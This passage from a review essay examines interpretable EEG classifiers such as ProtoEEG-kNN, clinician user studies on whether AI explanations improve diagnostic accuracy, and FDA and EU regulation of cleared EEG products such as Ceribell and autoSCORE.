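*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the brief discharges that occur between seizures. Its program, ProtoEEG-kNN, compares a one-second sample with all 12,411 training samples, finds the ten most similar and averages their labels. Eight experts voted on each sample, and its label is the share who saw a discharge. If the ten labels are 1, 1, 0.875, 0.875, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the output is 0.65. A clinician could look at all ten samples and redo the average, which makes this explanation more complete than one that shows three of 45 terms.

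The program measures similarity separately for each channel. It combines a learned similarity measure, like the one in ProtoPMed-EEG, with three handcrafted statistics: the voltage's range, variance and frequency content. It weights each channel according to how strongly SpikeNet, an existing discharge detector, responds to that channel when all the others are blank.

| Version | Accuracy on new patients |
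|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 81.15% |
| Without the handcrafted statistics | 80.91% |
| Without the statistics or the channel weights | 81.09% |
| Handcrafted statistics alone | 74.39% |
| SpikeNet | 77.12% |

The classification therefore depends almost entirely on the learned similarity, which nobody can read. Tang and colleagues keep the statistics and channel weights because these change which cases the program finds, and they consider the resulting matches much closer. They support this with examples but did not ask experts to compare the versions. Two versions with nearly the same accuracy could thus show a clinician different cases for the same sample, and both explanations would be faithful.

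Four neurologists and one EEG fellow compared ProtoEEG-kNN's matches with those of other methods. For each of 100 samples, they ranked four candidate matches without knowing where each came from. They ranked ProtoEEG-kNN's match first 47.4% of the time, Deep kNN's 37.0%, a randomly chosen sample with the same label 10.4%, and EEG-ProtoPNet's 5.2%.

EEG-ProtoPNet's poor result is the most informative. This earlier stage of the same program uses a limited set of learned reference cases, and its accuracy was 80.24%. So a network can be accurate and faithful by design and still show experts cases they find less similar than a random discharge. ProtoPMed-EEG performs a different task, but it also uses a limited set, and one of its users asked for more varied examples.

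The rankings measure which matches experts prefer, and the experts made no diagnoses. At least three quarters of the annotators had also called each of the 100 samples a discharge. The study therefore doesn't show how good the matches are for the samples a clinician would most want explained, which are doubtful waves and harmless ones that the program has wrongly flagged.

*Explainable Interictal Epileptiform Discharge Detection Method Based on Scalp EEG* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that labels an EEG segment by a vote among similar past segments. It also passes the descriptions of those past segments to a large language model, which writes a report describing the new one. Because only the vote determines the label, the report is not a faithful explanation of it.

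The program's balanced accuracy was 89.17% on recordings from 11 children in Wuhan. But the team cut a new five-second window every 0.05 seconds and used windows from the same children for training and testing, so a "similar past case" could share 99% of its signal with the sample it was supposed to explain. Balanced accuracy was 71.38% on the Temple University Hospital recordings, where the team used the official split between training and evaluation data.

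Zhu and colleagues scored the reports by how closely their wording matched reference texts. A report that names the wrong side of the head could still score well, because only one word would differ.

### Predictions with and without reasons

No EEG trial seems to have compared readers who saw only a model's predictions with readers who also saw its reasons. Alsherbini and colleagues still list the effect of AI on less experienced EEG readers as a question for future research. The closest experiment in epilepsy, *EpiScreen* (2026), tested a language model that looks for signs of epilepsy in clinical notes and highlights the sentences that influenced it most. It compared the model alone, clinicians alone, and clinicians who saw both the predictions and the highlighted sentences, so it can't show whether the highlighted sentences helped beyond the predictions.

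Other areas of medicine have better evidence. In a 2023 *JAMA* trial, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. According to pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), predictions with explanations from a standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

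*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel to ProtoPMed-EEG. It tested a network that estimates the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head and explains the estimate by showing parts of similar images. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated the age in 65 images, first unaided, then with the network's estimate, and finally with the estimate and the reasons. The sessions were at least a day apart.

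Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave 153 primary care doctors photographs of skin conditions. Each doctor saw a model's prediction either alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images or text from a language model.

| Source | Task | No help | Prediction only | Prediction and reasons | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
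| Barnett and colleagues | EEG patterns, share correct | 47% | Not tested | 71% | Not reported |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Age of foetus, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 9.4 days |
| Xu and colleagues | Skin conditions, share correct | 11.5% | 25.8 points higher | 17.7 points higher (written reasons) | About 79% |

In both studies that separated the effect of the prediction from that of the reasons, the prediction accounted for most or all of the improvement. Adding reasons reduced the ultrasound error by a further 1.4 days, while doctors in the skin study did 8.1 points worse with written reasons than with the prediction alone, but neither difference was statistically significant. An MIT News article by Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but chance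 could easily have produced the difference. Both studies were also too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, since Nicolson and colleagues had ten participants and Xu and colleagues split their doctors into eight groups of about 19.

In the ultrasound study, the average gain was small, but participants differed widely. Six became more accurate when they saw the reasons and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Experience, age and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. One participant complained that the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the image. Every participant saw the reasons last, so practice may explain some of the gain.

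Participants in that study had a larger average error than the network alone, even when they could see its estimate. They agreed with the network only about 70% of the time. If the same happened with ProtoPMed-EEG, a user could improve a lot and still do worse than the network.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how much of the calculation their screen showed. With the original network, the four most important reference images would have covered an average of 42% of the calculation. They removed weak connections until four images covered 80%. Users in Barnett and colleagues' study saw one of 45 reference cases.

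A model's reasons may affect people's confidence more than their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports that explanations increased 116 clinicians' trust in the model and confidence in their own diagnoses, compared with AI support without explanations, but did not make them more accurate. In the ultrasound study, participants' confidence also rose slightly when they saw the reasons, but their trust in the model did not.

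Greater confidence is useful if it rises mainly when the clinician is right. Xu and colleagues found some evidence that written reasons have this effect. The correlation between doctors' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 when they saw written reasons, compared with 0.08 without any help. The prediction itself may account for part of that difference. However, the benefit remained when the prediction was wrong, while other kinds of help then made doctors' confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy.

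### Do reasons help clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

Jabbour and colleagues used a biased model to test whether explanations help clinicians spot a model's bad reasons and overrule it. The explanations did not help, although clinicians who can see a model's reasons should be able to do this.

Xu and colleagues' result looks more encouraging, because wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with them. But the doctors named the right condition only 11.5% of the time without help. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, so wrong advice could have spoiled only about 0.3 correct answers per doctor. The result therefore can't show whether the doctors resisted the errors or just had few correct answers to lose. The team also gave the task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the model more than the doctors did, which suggests that expertise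 offers some protection.

The same team tested 623 people without medical training on an easier task, telling melanomas from harmless moles. Unaided, they were right 69.7% of the time. When they saw the model's prediction alone, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points if the model was right and fell by 14.6 points if it was wrong. With written reasons, it rose by 13.4 points and fell by 21.1 points. The reasons made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct.

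Medical training doesn't fully protect people from misleading explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

ProtoPMed-EEG's users fall somewhere between these groups. Barnett and colleagues propose it for nurses and doctors in hospitals without round-the-clock neurologists, and people like these got fewer than half of the samples right without help. Suppose the network labels a muscle artefact as periodic discharges and displays a textbook example next to it. An expert would probably notice the difference, but a nurse might see only that both traces are spiky. The network also always shows its nearest reference case,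 even when the match is poor. Users could spot a poor match from the similarity score, but the screen in the user study did not include it.

The form of the explanation can also matter. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists in a randomised experiment improved most when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were at greater risk of following incorrect advice when it gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings.

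Some studies find that explanations help people judge when to rely on a model. A review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes an experiment in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also reports that clinicians were more likely to over-rely on the model when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short, as it often is in intensive care.

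The timing of a model's advice may matter as much as its content. Xu and colleagues asked half of their participants to make a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer and showed the rest the answer first. Among doctors who received written reasons, the share who were right only when the model was right was 19 points higher if they saw the answer first. The order made no difference to final accuracy. Even so, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, presents the stronger deference as a weakness in doctors' resistance to errors.

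Asking EEG readers to commit to an answer before they see the model's would be easy for a routine recording. It is harder with a seizure alarm, because the doctor learns the model's conclusion from the alarm before looking at the trace.

### What do EEG readers want a model to explain?

There is little direct evidence on this. In the nearest study, *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), eight doctors from two German epilepsy centres diagnosed patients from short case reports, with no EEG to read. The ten patients had epileptic seizures, fainting episodes or psychogenic non-epileptic seizures, which look like epilepsy but have psychological causes. The doctors wrote down the reasons for their diagnoses, then rated three computer-generated explanations for each case on whether they were understandable, plausible and complete. They also rated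 whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague.

A good test of an EEG model's explanation is to compare it with one a colleague would give. A neurologist defending a reading would probably mention the wave's shape, its spread across the electrodes and the slow wave after it. ProtoPMed-EEG and ProtoEEG-kNN leave the reader to work these out from the examples. An explanation in clinical terms would be more familiar, but it wouldn't settle every dispute, since the experts in Yuan and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether a wave met those criteria.

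Clinicians in other fields also seem to prefer familiar reasoning. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, they trusted the Centor score, a checklist used to assess sore throats, more than a model that listed each feature's contribution. Their trust in a model that showed similar examples did not differ significantly from their trust in the checklist.

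Examples have to look right to the specialist, though. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists reviewed a case-based network for breast scans and found its benign reference cases more clinically meaningful than its malignant ones. ProtoPMed-EEG's matches were also weakest for seizures, although this was measured by counting neighbours rather than by asking experts.

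Clinicians may prefer explanations that don't help them. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* discusses the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice leads people to trust a model more than they should. A survey of EEG readers would therefore need to measure their decisions as well as their opinions. The ultrasound study measured both, and the participants who called the reasons helpful were generally the ones whose estimates had improved. If EEG readers can judge what helps them equally well, they could decide whether to keep the reasons on the screen after trying them.

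## What must a transparent classifier still show before it is used on patients?

Even if clinicians make better decisions when they can see a model's reasons, its developer must satisfy a medical device regulator before hospitals can use the model routinely. US law gives some weight to whether a clinician can check a program's reasoning, but this doesn't help EEG classifiers.

### The US test for decision-support software

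The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that helps to diagnose disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions. Exempt software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
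2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An EEG classifier fails the first condition, however well it meets the fourth. The guidance's main example of a signal is the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart, but its definition covers any system that measures something from within or on the body for a medical purpose, typically with sensors. EEG electrodes clearly fit that definition.

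Two of the examples show that readability matters little here. One program analyzes five successive intervals between heartbeats and suggests follow-up if the rhythm appears irregular. A clinician could check five numbers in seconds, but FDA still treats the program as a device. FDA also treats as a device a program that calculates the fractal dimension of a skin lesion, a measure related to a feature that some EEG classifiers use.

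The 2026 text adds that single measurements, such as routine vital signs, generally don't form a pattern. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes this as more a clarification of the 2022 guidance than a change. The addition doesn't help EEG software, which analyses a continuous recording. A program that worked from a neurologist's written report could meet the first condition, but the neurologist would already have read the trace.

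A seizure alarm would also fail the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

The "basis" that a clinician must be able to review also includes more than the model's calculation. The agency recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the data it relies on and the validation results, plus a warning when a patient's data are missing or corrupt. Its example of a failure is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten sites but doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the validation data or the variables that most influenced each recommendation.

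A product that fails the test can still be sold if the developer gets FDA's permission. For EEG software, this is usually a 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. FDA may also give more specific advice, since Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

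### The European rules

In the European Union, the 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if the decision could lead to serious deterioration or an operation, and to class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. A program that helps to choose which brain tissue to remove would be in class IIb or III. For all three classes, the manufacturer must have the product examined by a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. It must also provide a clinical evaluation and keep monitoring the device after release.

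The AI Act classes AI in devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk and adds duties for it. Article 13 requires a developer to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance in specific groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Neither article explicitly requires a calculation a person can follow, so a well-documented deep network could probably comply.

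These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first. Even after that date, a manufacturer can keep selling a model that was already lawfully on the market, without new obligations, as long as its design doesn't materially change. An opaque EEG classifier on sale in July 2028 could therefore avoid the transparency duties for years.

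DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the postponement became law, describes a separate proposal to exclude medical devices from the high-risk rules unless the European Commission later brings them back.

### What cleared EEG products disclose

FDA publishes a summary of each 510(k) clearance, and three of these summaries cover products for the three decisions. The first is for Ceribell's seizure detector, which raises an alarm (FDA, 2025). The second is for Holberg EEG's autoSCORE, which marks abnormal stretches of scalp EEG (FDA, 2025). The third is for EZTrack, which scores each electrode to help evaluate focal epilepsy, including before surgery. The consultancy Innolitics hosts a copy of the EZTrack summary.

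| Product and clearance | Algorithm | Training data | Test on stored recordings | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceribell, April 2025 | No description of features | No size or source | 1,701 patients | 93.9% of seizure episodes found, 0.18 false alarms per hour |
| autoSCORE 2.0, April 2025 | Convolutional network | "A large training dataset" | 80 recordings | 92.6% of abnormal and 83.3% of normal recordings correctly labelled |
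| EZTrack, December 2020 | "Fragility" of each electrode, no formula | No description | 91 surgical patients | Higher average score after successful surgery, no error rates |

None of the three summaries presents interpretability as a reason for clearance. Each company argued that its product was equivalent to an earlier one and submitted software tests and a comparison with experts or surgical outcomes. All three products are labeled as giving no diagnostic conclusion, and clinicians are supposed to look at the EEG themselves. So the regulator relies on clinicians being able to read the EEG, even if they can't interpret the model. Clinicians are also expected to check the EEG when a product displays readable features. Persyst 14, to which EZTrack's maker compared its product, displays spectrograms and amplitude trends, but under its terms of use, clinicians should always interpret these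 alongside the original waveforms.

Ceribell reports errors by age, which is more useful to a hospital than a list of features. For the lowest alarm level, at which seizures fill at least 10% of the time, the software raised 0.27 false alarms per hour in children aged 1 to 11 and 0.13 in adults, or about six a day compared with three. It found 96% of such episodes in both groups but 87% in patients aged 12 to 17.

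Some of the figures are less certain than they look. For nearly continuous seizures in 12- to 17-year-olds, the summary gives a detection rate of 100% with a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100%, based on only ten episodes. The interval probably comes from resampling the data, which can only produce successes when all ten episodes were detected. Standard formulas put the lower limit at roughly 69% to 72%. The company's minimum for passing was 70%, so the choice of formula could determine whether this result passes.

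For autoSCORE, the comparison product set a low standard. Holberg tested encevis, an older spike detector, on the same 80 recordings, and encevis marked at least one spike in all 31 that experts judged free of epileptiform discharges. autoSCORE wrongly flagged 7 of those 31. The comparison was harsh on encevis because a single false marker in hours of EEG counted as an error, and because about half of the recordings came from children, while encevis is meant only for adults. Still, equivalence to an existing product is weak evidence that a program is accurate enough.

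EZTrack's evidence is the hardest to interpret. The program was more confident in the zone clinicians had marked in patients whose seizures stopped than in patients whose seizures returned, by 0.627 on a standardised scale (p = 0.02). If the scores followed normal distributions, a randomly chosen patient whose seizures stopped would outscore one whose seizures returned only about two times in three. The summary includes no test of whether surgeons who saw the heatmap chose better tissue to remove.

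### Evidence for an alarm, a diagnosis and an operation

Ceribell's test was large, and its experts didn't see the software's output, but it replayed stored recordings, so it can't show whether a nurse would have called a doctor or whether the patient would have received treatment sooner. A prospective test of an alarm would run live, ideally with some intensive care units using the software and others not, and compare the time to treatment and the number of patients who received seizure drugs unnecessarily. People with no ties to the developer should choose the expert readers. They should also report how much the results change with a different panel, as Alsherbini and colleagues did.

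After release, staff notice false alarms but not missed seizures, so a hospital needs experts to read many of the recordings that raised no alarm. If one in 500 of these contains status epilepticus, roughly the rate in the paediatric study of a commercial algorithm, a hospital that rereads 100 has only an 18% chance of finding a single miss. Hospitals would have to pool their results. Ceribell's clearance includes an update plan that lets the company change the algorithm without a new application if the new version passes the same criteria on independent data. The plan doesn't detect a drop in accuracy when the patients or equipment change.

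For diagnosis, the test should include consecutive patients referred for suspected epilepsy, preferably before they start treatment. Holberg's 80 recordings included only 12 normal ones, so the 95% confidence interval for specificity ran from 58% to 100%. Measuring a specificity of 83% to within five percentage points would take about 210 normal recordings. Developers also need to report results at a realistic prevalence. In Holberg's test, 97% of the recordings that autoSCORE labeled abnormal were abnormal, but so were 85% of all the recordings. At a clinic where 30% are abnormal, about 70% of its "abnormal" labels would be correct, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

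The reference standard is a bigger problem, because experts who read the same EEG all miss what it doesn't show. A stronger standard would be a diagnosis confirmed by at least a year of follow-up or by a video-EEG recording of one of the patient's attacks. A study listed in the ISRCTN trial registry tests SCORE-AI, another Holberg algorithm, at a centre that had no part in training it, but the study still uses the centre's routine EEG reading as the standard.

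The word "prospective" also needs checking, because it doesn't always mean that a study followed new patients. In ISRCTN's *Accuracy of EEG classification by autoSCORE algorithm compared with human experts*, it means only that the team fixed the algorithm before the test, which prevents tuning to the results. Samanta and colleagues tested their classifier, which uses readable features, only on stored recordings, but they conclude that it can support screening and triage in clinics.

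Qamar and colleagues call for validating classifiers used in surgery against outcomes after the operation, and the best evidence would be a randomised trial like EPINOV. Developers should report results separately for patients with and without a visible lesion, for different lobes, and for patients whose seizures start in several places, where the correct surgical margin is unclear even to experts. Because each hospital operates on few patients, monitoring would require a shared registry that records what the classifier highlighted, what the surgeon removed and whether seizures returned over several years.

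### Interpretability or testing?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the ProtoPMed-EEG and ProtoEEG-kNN papers, argues for interpretable models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation added after training must be wrong in places, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also thinks interpretable models can often be just as accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities. She therefore suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well.

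ProtoPMed-EEG supports the claim about accuracy, since it did at least as well as the black-box network it came from. It also shows that the rule would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to decide whether a model with an unreadable similarity measure counts as interpretable.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the bioethicist Alex John London argues that regulators should ask for proof that a system is accurate and reliable at a specific task, and limit it to that task. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories have led them to treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. In epilepsy, for example, high-frequency oscillations had a convincing rationale as a marker but did not help surgeons in the Dutch trial.

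London's argument depends on the quality of the tests, and the clearances above were based on stored recordings, in one case only 80. Detectors also lose accuracy at new hospitals, where the original test no longer applies. Readable features can then help engineers look for the cause, as in Rehman and Mun's study, but this helps developers rather than the clinicians who use the model.

The two positions conflict only if the opaque model performs better. Suppose an opaque detector finds 95 of 100 seizures and a readable one finds 90, with the same number of false alarms. Requiring the readable one means missing five more seizures. Its explanations won't help catch them, because a missed seizure raises no alarm and nobody is prompted to check. By contrast, a clinician who reviews a diagnosis or a surgical map sees the result even when it is negative, so a visible reason might expose the mistake.
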